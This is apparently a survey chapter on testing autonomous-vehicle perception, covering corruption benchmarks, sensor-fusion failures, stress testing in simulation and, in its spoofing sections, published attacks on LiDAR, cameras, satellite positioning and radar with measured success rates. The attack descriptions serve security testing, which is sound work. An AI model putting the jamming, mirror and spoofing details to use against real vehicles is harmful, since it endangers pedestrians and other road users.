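The resilience rate is the share of its clean score that a model keeps when the data is corrupted. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by averaging the model's scores over three levels of corruption and dividing by the clean score. For any one corruption, the resilience rate and the relative drop add up to 100%.

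The next table applies these formulas to Zhuo and colleagues' results under snow. Their score is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true vehicle regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. To calculate the corruption error, the table takes 100 minus this score as the error and uses LSS, the oldest of the four models, as the baseline.

| Model | Clean score | Snow score | Relative drop | Resilience rate | Corruption error |
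|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.03 | 10.26 | 68.9% | 31.1% | 1.00 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.70 | 17.40 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 0.92 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.80 | 16.08 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0.94 |
| BEVFormer | 46.70 | 28.11 | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.80 |

SimpleBEV is the best model on clean data, nine points ahead of BEVFormer, but in snow it is almost eleven points behind BEVFormer. Choosing a model for a snowy city by clean score alone would therefore lead to the wrong choice. Second place depends on the formula. SimpleBEV has a lower corruption error than GaussianLSS because it still scores higher in snow, but GaussianLSS keeps more of its clean score. Thai and colleagues point out that a model can have a smaller relative drop simply because it does worse on clean data, so the relative drop should always be reported with the clean score.

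SimpleBEV scored between 16.3 and 17.7 under all seven non-hostile corruptions, so brightening the images did about as much damage as blacking out up to four of the six cameras. Such different faults would not normally have equal effects. Part of the drop may come from something the runs shared, such as how the software prepared the altered images. Another team should reproduce the reversal before anyone relies on it.

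Averaging over many corruptions can also hide a severe weakness. MoME scored 71.2 mAP on clean data and averaged 62.2 across 21 corruptions at level 2, but its score fell to 10.8 under LiDAR crosstalk alone.

### How the benchmarks developed

ImageNet-C applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ordinary photographs. In 2023, several groups adapted the idea to driving. nuScenes-C and KITTI-C tested 3D object detectors under weather, sensor noise, motion and misalignment corruptions. nuScenes-R focused on sensor failures, such as a dead LiDAR or blocked cameras. RoboBEV tested bird's-eye-view models, and Robo3D tested LiDAR models. In 2024, MultiCorrupt tested models that combine camera and LiDAR data under ten kinds of degradation, and showed that robustness depends heavily on how a model combines the data.

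### Fusion when a sensor fails

Many sensor fusion models depend almost entirely on LiDAR, although fusion should protect a car when one sensor fails. Zhang and colleagues removed one type of sensor at a time on nuScenes. They report mAP for models including Grace-BEV, their modified version of BEVFusion, and a version of BEVFusion trained with sensors randomly switched off.

| Model | Clean | No LiDAR | No cameras |
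|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with random sensor loss in training | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Without LiDAR, BEVFusion detected essentially nothing, although all six cameras still worked. A camera-only detector that the team trained scored 32.6 on the same data, so the images contained plenty of usable information. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the model learning to rely on LiDAR during training. When the LiDAR data are missing, the combined description of the scene no longer resembles anything the rest of the network was trained to process.

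Randomly switching off sensors in training helped only a little and lowered the score on clean data by almost 11 points. Grace-BEV first trains a separate camera pathway, then learns how much weight to give it. This raised the score without LiDAR to about the level of the camera-only detector. CMT and MEFormer, which use a different fusion design, did even better.

Partial failures also substantially lowered BEVFusion's score, to 41.2 with only four LiDAR beams and 20.2 with LiDAR coverage cut to 120°. Snow had a threshold effect, with scores of 59.4, 48.8, 28.1, 7.0 and 0.5 at the five levels. At level 4, CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, beat BEVFusion with a score of 11.9, although it was more than ten points worse in clear weather. Adding corrupted camera data to corrupted LiDAR data made detection worse.

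A sensor that sends corrupted data can therefore do more harm than one that sends none. Thai and colleagues added small trainable modules to an existing detector, Focals Conv-F, to repair such data, and left the rest of the detector unchanged. Snow had cut the detector's car-detection score on KITTI-C from 85.9 to 34.6, and the modules raised it to 54.7. On MoME, the same approach did not help when the LiDAR was missing, because the modules had no LiDAR data to repair.

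### End-to-end and vision-language models

Testers score an end-to-end driving model on its planned path rather than on a list of detected objects. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) laid real images of lens dirt over the camera images in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into one score. The GTRS-Dense model scored 44.9 with clean lenses, 40.0 with fingerprints, 34.6 with frost and 21.0 with heavy mud.

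The team then gave the model older street-level photographs of the road ahead, which are unaffected by mud on the car's cameras. Its score rose to 48.6 with clean lenses and 32.8 with heavy mud. Photographs can be out of date or come from the wrong place, so the team also supplied images from 500 meters away. The clean-lens score fell only to 45.3, still slightly above the original model's.

Other driving systems build on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports how far the paths planned by such models stray from the path a human drove. For one model, the average error was 0.39 meters on clean images, 0.40 in medium darkness and 0.91 in the most severe darkness. Its rate of predicted collisions rose from 0.14% to 0.46%, but only in the most severe darkness, so a test that stopped at medium darkness would have missed the problem.

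A vision-language model can also appear robust because it ignores the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested answered driving questions about as well with corrupted images as with clean ones, and many did about as well with no image at all. They could guess from the wording of the question or give the most common answer, such as "going straight" for a car's direction. Testers therefore need a control run with the image removed, because a small drop in score under fog is evidence of robustness only if removing the image causes a large drop.

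*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters for safety because a car can switch to a fallback when its model becomes less confident in fog, but a model that is wrong and still confident won't trigger the switch.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

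All these results come from simulated fog, so they may not hold in real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of street images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that researchers do not need to collect real images for this purpose. That conclusion goes too far for a safety test, because a correlation between average scores helps to rank models but does not show how far a particular model's score will fall in real fog. The study also covers only camera images, so its findings may not apply to LiDAR.

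Synthetic fog that looks right to a person can still differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog to an established method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on this fog and then on real foggy images, using the usual settings, the detectors did worse on real fog than those trained only on real images, apparently because they had learned quirks of the synthetic fog. Making the detectors adapt ten times faster while training on the real images turned the loss into a small gain.

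Testers can base severity levels on measurements of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, accepts a level of synthetic rain or snow only if selected features of the image fall within the middle 80% of the range found in real photographs. This rules out unrealistically heavy weather but does not test whether models rank in the same order in real rain as in synthetic rain.

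Datasets recorded in bad weather avoid the problem of making simulated weather realistic. Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 kilometers of driving with cameras, LiDAR and radar. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset has 7,000 frames from snowy roads, and ACDC has about 1,000 foggy images. However, researchers cannot make the fog thicker while keeping the street and traffic the same. Mohamed and Huang add that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in dense fog, so there are fewer objects to detect. A change in score may come from the emptier street instead of the fog.

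Synthetic and real fog data work best together. Synthetic fog can show at what density a model starts to fail, because everything else in the scene stays the same. Recordings of real fog at a similar density can then show whether the model fails there too.

### Faults that arrive together

Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, but a winter storm can cover a camera and fill the LiDAR data with false points at the same time. Hao and colleagues tested combinations on MapTR, a model that draws lane lines and crossings from camera and LiDAR data. It kept 78.7% of its score on clean data after a camera failure and 85.0% under LiDAR crosstalk. With both faults it kept 58.1%, less than the roughly 67% expected if they did independent damage (0.787 × 0.850).

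Not every pair interacts like this. When the team combined the camera failure with a LiDAR calibration fault, MapTR kept 77.4%, almost exactly what multiplication predicts. Crosstalk probably does more damage without the cameras because the model can no longer check false LiDAR points against the images. Testing every pair of 20 corruptions would take 190 combinations even at a single severity level, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause or that disable a sensor and its backup.

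### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training the model on the corruptions the benchmark uses. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, describes training a detector on six LiDAR corruptions at level 4 of 5. This is a reasonable way to make a model more robust, but if the test uses the same six corruptions, its inputs are no longer out-of-distribution for that model.

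The usual remedy is to keep some corruptions out of training. Zhuo and colleagues trained an add-on for bird's-eye-view models with fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack, then tested it on five corruptions held out of training. With the add-on, the LSS model scored 28.4 in snow, one of the held-out corruptions, the same as it scored in fog.

Even so, some of the unseen corruptions resembled those used in training. Lost frames and blacked-out cameras both remove views of the road, and brightness and darkness both rescale the same pixel values. A stricter test would leave a whole family of corruptions out of training, such as every kind of missing data, and withhold the exact settings from the developers until they finish training.

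## Testing against sensor spoofing

In a spoofing test, an adversary chooses the input. Fog thins a whole LiDAR scan, but an attacker can remove just the points that show a pedestrian, and can try again if the attack fails. An average over random trials is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Testers have to state what the attacker knows, what they can change, from where and for how long, and then search for the worst outcome within those limits.

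### Describing the attacker

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) studies attacks on localization, in which a vehicle works out its position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. It assumes an attacker beside the road who can identify the LiDAR model from its appearance, knows the route in advance, as anyone would with an autonomous bus, and wants to push the vehicle out of its lane. In experiments with real ground vehicles, the attack produced position errors of at least 4.2 meters, more than the width of a typical lane, in all three localization programs tested.

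The description also has to say which sensors the attacked vehicle uses to locate itself. *SLAMSpoof* assumes a vehicle that relies on LiDAR alone, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack that also works in city streets and indoors, where LiDAR has plenty of landmarks to match. It also presents a way to detect the attack and reduce the position error using only inertial data. Most autonomous vehicles already collect this data, so the 4.2-meter error may not apply to vehicles that use it.

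Attackers also differ in whether they know the target's inner workings (white-box) or not (black-box). A system that withstands a black-box attacker may still fail against someone who has studied the sensor.

### What false signals do to each sensor

LiDAR attacks inject false points, which can make a car brake for a nonexistent obstacle, or remove real points, which can make it hit a real obstacle. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks Against LiDAR* (2025) reports that most studies use laser light, but that electromagnetic interference can also add points, remove them or shut a sensor down. It describes tests on five commercial LiDARs.

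Some attacks use mirrors and send no signal of their own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggered hazardous driving. *MirrorDrift* (2026) caused position errors of up to 6.03 meters on a recent automotive LiDAR with built-in protection against interference. Such protection is meant to reject pulses from other sources, while a mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses back to it.

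Camera attacks use printed or projected images. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and Tesla's Autopilot braked for it. A road sign hidden in a digital billboard advertisement made the car stop.

False satellite signals shift a car's calculated position. In 2019 Regulus, a company that sells protection against such signals, reported that it had made a Tesla brake suddenly, accelerate and leave a highway at the wrong point. The lane-keeping cameras kept the car on the road, according to RNT Foundation's *Fooling LiDAR, the auto-drive failsafe*. Other sensors do not always limit the effect. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen and colleagues added false satellite positions to six recorded drives and fed the altered recordings to localization software that also used LiDAR and inertial data. With its most effective settings, the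 attack moved the calculated position off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording. It worked because the software relied more on satellite data when it was less sure of its other sensors.

Attackers spoof radar by sending false echoes. *MadRadar* (2024), by Hunt and colleagues, showed with a prototype that an attacker who did not know a radar's settings in advance could add, remove or move objects in its output.

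### Nine LiDARs compared

Until 2023, researchers studied LiDAR spoofing mainly on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. They also assumed that an attacker could place false points in any chosen shape, such as the back of a car, although nobody had measured how well this worked. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) tested this assumption on nine LiDARs, three older-generation and six newer-generation.

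| LiDAR | Feature that affects the attack | Can the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | Yes |
| VLP-32c, VLS-128 | Fire several lasers at once | No |
| OS1-32, Horizon, L515, Pixell, Helios | Vary the timing of their pulses at random | No |
| XT32 | Sends coded pairs of pulses | No |

The assumption held only for the VLP-16, an old sensor, so earlier studies had overestimated how well their attacks would work on others. On the VLP-16 itself, the attack was much stronger than those studies had supposed. The team placed more than 6,000 false points in chosen shapes, compared with about 200 in earlier work. A nearby vehicle produces roughly 2,000 points, so an attacker could copy one directly, without exploiting a weakness in the detection software.

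Attackers could still add shapeless clutter to the newer sensors' data, from 19,182 points on the Horizon to 28 on the OS1-32. The low count for the OS1-32 does not show that it is secure, because the team could not obtain a suitable laser for it.

Removing objects proved easier than adding fake ones. The best existing removal attack had to predict when the sensor would fire, so it failed on the newer sensors. Sato and colleagues introduced a form of jamming that needs no prediction because it floods the sensor with pulses until the real echoes are lost. Outdoors, the jamming hid five real cars from a detector used in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in every scan for more than 10 seconds. The XT32 sensor, which uses coded pulses, lost only 113 points to jamming.

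The team also tested how five detector designs respond. Some group points into small boxes of space, some process points directly, and some do both. The team compared five pretrained versions of one design, PointPillars: four trained on KITTI, Lyft, nuScenes and Waymo data, and the one used in Apollo. When the simulated sensor varied its pulse timing, the five designs accepted between 16% and 34% of fake cars on average. The training data made a much bigger difference than the design. The Apollo version of PointPillars accepted 10% of fake cars, the Waymo version 16%, the Lyft version 90% and the nuScenes version all of them.

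The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a car from as few as 10 points. This made them easy to fool by injecting a few false points, but it also helped them withstand removal attacks, which try to hide a real car, better than the Apollo and Waymo versions did. A tester who tried only injection would therefore choose the detectors that are more vulnerable to removal.

### From measurements to a simulated attack

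Nobody can test every detector against a real laser at every distance, so researchers turn measured effects into a formula and apply it to recorded scans. For injection, Sato and colleagues used

*x′* = *x* + (*r* + *e* + *f*)*u*

Here *x* is the intended position of a false point, *x′* is where it lands, and *u* is the direction of the laser beam. The error from the sensor's random timing is *r*, *e* is a separate error for each point, and *f* is an error that all points in a scan share. On the VLP-16, *e* had a standard deviation of about 10 centimeters and *f* about 35. To imitate coded pulses, the software keeps only a random selection of the false points. To imitate removal, it deletes or scatters each real point with a probability measured at the point's horizontal angle. This probability is close to 100% in the middle of the attacked area and lower toward the edges.

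A LiDAR records the direction of each beam it fires, so spoofing can falsify only the distance, and all the errors lie along the beam. A 2022 model by Hallyburton and colleagues did not include this constraint. It moved false points an average of 1 meter forward and 1 meter up, which would leave a fake car floating above the road. Sato and colleagues found that this model generally made attacks look less successful than they were.

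The defensive features have a large effect in the simulation. The Helios has the weakest timing variation of the five sensors that use this defense, with a standard deviation equivalent to 1.5 meters. That variation still cut the share of fake cars accepted by the KITTI-trained PointPillars from 100% to 2%, though another detector, SECOND, accepted 54%.

The team then ran Apollo in a driving simulator. The car approached a stationary sedan at 40 km/h, and the jamming began at a set distance from it. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

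| Distance when jamming began | VLP-16 | VLP-32c | Helios | XT32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 17 m | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 18 to 20 m | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the XT32 sensor, the attack had hidden the sedan from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of trials, yet it caused no collisions, probably because Apollo tracks objects over time and can cope with an occasional missed detection. In this case, testing the detector alone made the danger look greater than it was.

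### Attacks at driving speed

The XT32 did well because the attacker knew little about it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested an adapted attack that uses some knowledge of how the sensor scans. It removed 96% of the XT32's points in an area 20° wide, while the original jamming removed at most about 20%. It also hid a real car from Apollo's detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds, at a distance of 12 meters.

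The team then tested the attacks on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof toward a pedestrian standing beside the lane, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, with the attacker up to 110 meters away. The team used the original jamming against the Horizon and the adapted attack against the AT128, which uses coded pulses. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are from runs at 60 km/h.

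| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the Horizon worked. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 meters to brake, plus 17 meters if it takes a second to react, and the detector almost never found the pedestrian from that far away.

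The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 meters, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the detector otherwise always found. Between 20 and 30 meters, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack. Without the no-attack runs, a reader could mistake these misses for successful attacks. The Horizon runs used a detector from the sensor's manufacturer, while the AT128 runs used Apollo's, which may not have suited the sensor.

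No driving software controlled the car in these runs. In a separate test, Autoware drove a small vehicle fitted with the older VLP-32c. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the inflatable. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Sato and colleagues think a crash at full speed is very likely feasible. That is a reasonable inference from the two experiments, but neither demonstrated it.

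### Newer detectors

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) applied simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset and tested nine detectors. Five use one scan at a time, and four combine 4 to 32 scans. The table shows some results for the densest fake parked vehicles and the widest removal attack.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Fake vehicles accepted | Real vehicles lost |
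|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data are better at resisting attacks that hide real vehicles, but accept more fake ones. The number of scans a detector uses appears to matter more than its clean score. DSVT, which uses a single scan, has a much better clean score than CenterPoint-4f, which uses several. Yet DSVT accepts fewer fakes and loses more real vehicles, as the other single-scan detectors do.

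Ordinary accuracy scores barely change under the injection attack. MSF-8f misclassified more than half the fake vehicles as real, but its average score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Each fake vehicle adds one false detection to a scene with many correct ones, so testers have to count successful attacks separately.

*ATLAS* and the nine-LiDAR study also define a successful attack differently, so their percentages are not comparable. *ATLAS* counts a real vehicle as lost unless a predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, so its count includes vehicles that the detector found but placed badly. The nine-LiDAR study counted a vehicle as hidden only if no detection overlapped it at all. For fake vehicles, *ATLAS* is stricter, requiring 70% overlap where the nine-LiDAR study accepted any.

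*ATLAS* also partly repeats the old mistake of generalizing from one sensor. Its removal rates match those measured on the AT128, where the attack removed 90% of points across an area 60° wide. The same attack removed only 38% across that width on the XT32. Its fake vehicles have realistic shapes, which the nine-LiDAR study could produce only on the VLP-16. The results show how detectors would respond if an attacker had these abilities against Waymo's sensors, but nobody has established that an attacker could have them. Zhang and colleagues say that tests with real attack hardware are still needed.

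### Fake signs and commercial cars

Attacks on road signs have carried over poorly from research models to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a camera with printed patches, and tested them on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Each car recognized the unaltered signs it supported in all three runs.

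Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model hid the sign, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacks weren't designed for. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One method had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

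Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be one reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after passing its location. This memory can protect a car from attacks that hide real signs, but it can also make the car more vulnerable to fake ones. To hide a sign, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability of hiding it throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, it would succeed about 88% of the time.

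Memory cannot explain all the results, because the car that the attacks fooled had it and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the research models and the cars' own software probably matter too. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which gave them more time to recognize each sign than at normal speed, so the attacks' low success rate may not hold on faster roads.

### Testing the defenses

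Testers should score a defense on at least two measures: the share of attacks it stops and how often it raises a false alarm. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scan would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and almost no hour of driving includes a real attack. Testers should measure false alarms in rain, fog and heavy traffic as well as in clear weather, because bad data from ordinary causes can resemble an attack.

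Nassi and colleagues tested software that checks whether an object in a camera image is real or projected. It caught 99.4% of the projections with no false alarms. That does not prove that the true false-alarm rate is zero. If the software raised none in 3,000 independent images, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

**Pulse coding.** A LiDAR can mark its own pulses and reject echoes that do not match. Existing products vary the interval between two pulses, the kind of code the adapted attack defeated. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that also varies the relative strength of the pulses. Under jamming, the prototype kept 73% of its measurements with the code and none without it. With no attack, it kept all of them, so the code did not reject genuine echoes.

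In the high-speed road tests, an attack had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely, so keeping 73% could be enough. But the 73% figure comes from an indoor test that covered only the original jamming and applied the code to recorded data afterward instead of inside the sensor. More complex codes also shorten the sensor's range, because eye-safety rules limit total laser power. Dividing that power among *N* pulses reduces the range by a factor of about √*N*, so four pulses per measurement would halve it.

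Cameras could expose a fake object in LiDAR data, but a detector that combines the two sensors can still be fooled. *ATLAS* tested one such detector, which accepted 37% of the dense fake parked vehicles, as many as the worst single-scan LiDAR detector, even though the attack changed only the LiDAR data. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on driving sensors, traces how a LiDAR error can lead to a collision when the combined system relies mostly on LiDAR. A separate check that compares the sensors might stop the error earlier. Researchers at Duke University favor stereo cameras, which can estimate distance. However, Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles* quotes one of them as saying that no software had been sufficiently validated to decide when the cameras and LiDAR disagree or how to respond.

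Real cars move predictably, so software can track objects over time and reject those that move implausibly. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) warns that one such method may struggle with stationary objects, which would include a fake parked car. Zhang and colleagues added a memory of earlier scans to one detector. This reduced the share of real vehicles lost in the widest removal attack from 87% to 82%, but made the detector slightly more likely to accept fakes in most injection tests.

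Some early defenses tried to detect fake objects by looking for too few points or the wrong pattern of shadows. They relied on the assumption that an attacker could not fake a complete vehicle, which turned out to be false for the VLP-16 lidar. Jamming leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, and Sato and colleagues think it should not be hard to detect. Recovering the scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses the raw light signal because a jammed point cloud is close to random noise. A car that detects jamming but can't recover the scene needs a fallback, such as slowing down. Testers should include that fallback, because an attacker who only wants to block traffic succeeds if the car stops in its lane.

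### How likely are these attacks?

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) explained in *Demo* that for years many people did not regard LiDAR spoofing as a serious risk because it is hard to aim at a sensor on a moving car. The tests at 60 km/h weakened that argument. The team now sees no major technical obstacle to spoofing on public roads, although it concedes that its system is expensive and suited to straight, flat roads. It also says robotaxi companies may have their own defenses. The nine-LiDAR study could not include Waymo's sensors because they are not for sale.

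An attacker's motive is also uncertain. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might use spoofing to damage the reputation of self-driving services, but there are easier ways to disrupt them. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The Duke researchers consider the risk much greater for military vehicles, which can be valuable enough to justify a difficult attack.

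The likelihood of spoofing also depends on the sensor. False satellite navigation signals already affect ships, aircraft and phones near war zones, often without anyone targeting a particular vehicle. A company operating in such a region can estimate how often its cars will encounter these signals, as it would for fog.

For the other attacks, testers do not know how often they happen, but can estimate what an attacker would need. Attacks with mirrors and printed signs require little money or knowledge, so it makes sense to test them first. Laser attacks on a moving car require much more of both, but could be fatal. Testers should repeat the laser tests whenever a fleet changes its LiDAR model or detection software, since results for one model or software version often do not apply to another.

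## Searching for failures in simulation

A driving simulator lets testers run dangerous scenarios in a closed loop. They can randomize the traffic, weather and sensor errors, then count the collisions, but a mature driving system fails too rarely for this to work well.

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs on average, the probability that 100,000 random runs all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. It takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 random simulations of a commercial self-driving truck system, which took a little over 26 hours and produced no collisions. At that speed, 300,000 runs would take more than five months.

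Real traffic is even harder to sample. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. At ten steps a second, the lower probability means one crash in about 28,000 hours of driving.

Testers use algorithms that steer the simulation toward failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for these algorithms: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure.

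### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any car will crash if the simulator is hostile enough. An oncoming driver can swerve into its lane at the last moment, for example, and leave it no way to escape. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for failures that need only fairly likely events. Testers first write down a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each sensor error, gust of wind or movement by another driver. The search then works as follows:

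1. The simulator starts from a fixed scene.
2. At each time step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, and the simulator works out how the car responds.
3. The algorithm receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a score. Likely disturbances score just below zero and unlikely ones far below.
4. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which is usually bigger the further the car was from a collision.
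5. The algorithm uses the total score to choose better disturbances in the next run, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failed run with the highest total is the most probable one.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and its perception system reports the pedestrian's position four times. Each report is correct with probability 0.9, off by 1 meter with probability 0.09, and off by 3 meters with probability 0.01. The penalty for a run without a collision is 100 points plus 1 point for each meter by which the car missed the pedestrian.

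| Run | Position errors | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 3 m, 0 | 0.0073 | −4.9 | Collision | −4.9 |
| B | 1 m, 1 m, 1 m, 0 | 0.00066 | −7.3 | Collision | −7.3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.66 | −0.4 | Misses by 3 m | −103.4 |

Run C is by far the most probable, but it ranks last because of the penalty. Run A ranks above run B because one large error is about 11 times as likely as three small ones.

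That ranking depends on the disturbance model. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter, run B would be about 20 times as likely as run A, and engineers would work on small, persistent errors instead of single large ones. Engineers who choose a disturbance model carelessly can therefore end up working on the wrong problem.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They received the software in compiled form and could not see its internal state, so their algorithm controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It built a tree of seed sequences, mostly extending the branches with the best scores but sometimes trying less-explored ones. Replaying a saved sequence reproduces the failure exactly, which helps engineers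 debug it.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for disturbances that made one fail but not the other. A robotaxi company could use this method to check whether a software update has introduced a new failure.

The method returns the most likely failure path it has found, but a more likely one may exist. It also cannot prove that a system is safe. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists as an open question how confident testers can be when a search finds no failures.

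### Perception failures in rain

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) was an early application of such a search to driving perception. It tested three programs run in sequence: PointPillars detected objects in LiDAR data, a second program tracked them, and a third predicted where they would go. The search algorithm added simulated rain to data from 123 clear-weather drives in nuScenes. The rain removed some LiDAR points, shifted others and created false ones.

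A run counted as a failure if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 meters, or if the five most confident predictions of its path all ended more than 15 meters from its true position. The team compared the search with random sampling, giving each 2,000 tries per drive. The table shows the share of drives in which each method found a failure.

| Method | Rain of 20–40 mm an hour | Rain of 5–15 mm an hour | Lighter rain, prediction failures only |
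|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.9% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

The search did better in every comparison, and the prediction failures it found were also more probable than those found by random sampling. But it took 90 minutes per drive, while random sampling took 60. Random sampling also found failures in more than a fifth of the drives, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 runs.

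Another baseline, an attack that removes the LiDAR points a detector relies on most, found failures in 69.1% of drives. It removed an average of 8.1% of the affected vehicle's points, compared with 0.04% for the search in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues consider such concentrated removal unlikely in real weather. In a simpler demonstration on one turning car, the attack removed 112 points. Adaptive stress testing removed 15, all at one moment, and the system then predicted that the car would travel in the opposite direction.

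In one of the rain failures, a car in the next lane was moving straight ahead, but the system predicted that it would cut in front. A self-driving car might have braked hard for no reason, but the study could not show whether it would have because the test was open-loop.

### A commercial truck planner

Later work has tried to find varied failures instead of a single likely one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), also led by Delecki, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances. The algorithm runs each sequence in the simulator, keeps those that bring the car closest to failure, retrains the model on them and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies diffusion models to sensor noise, and up to 21.34% of the generated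 sequences caused a collision. An older sampling method produced too many examples of one rare failure pattern and too few of others.

Warner and colleagues tested both approaches on the commercial truck system. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, helped fund the work, and three of its employees are co-authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway while the search algorithm adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Each algorithm trained on 1,000 runs before the evaluation in the table.

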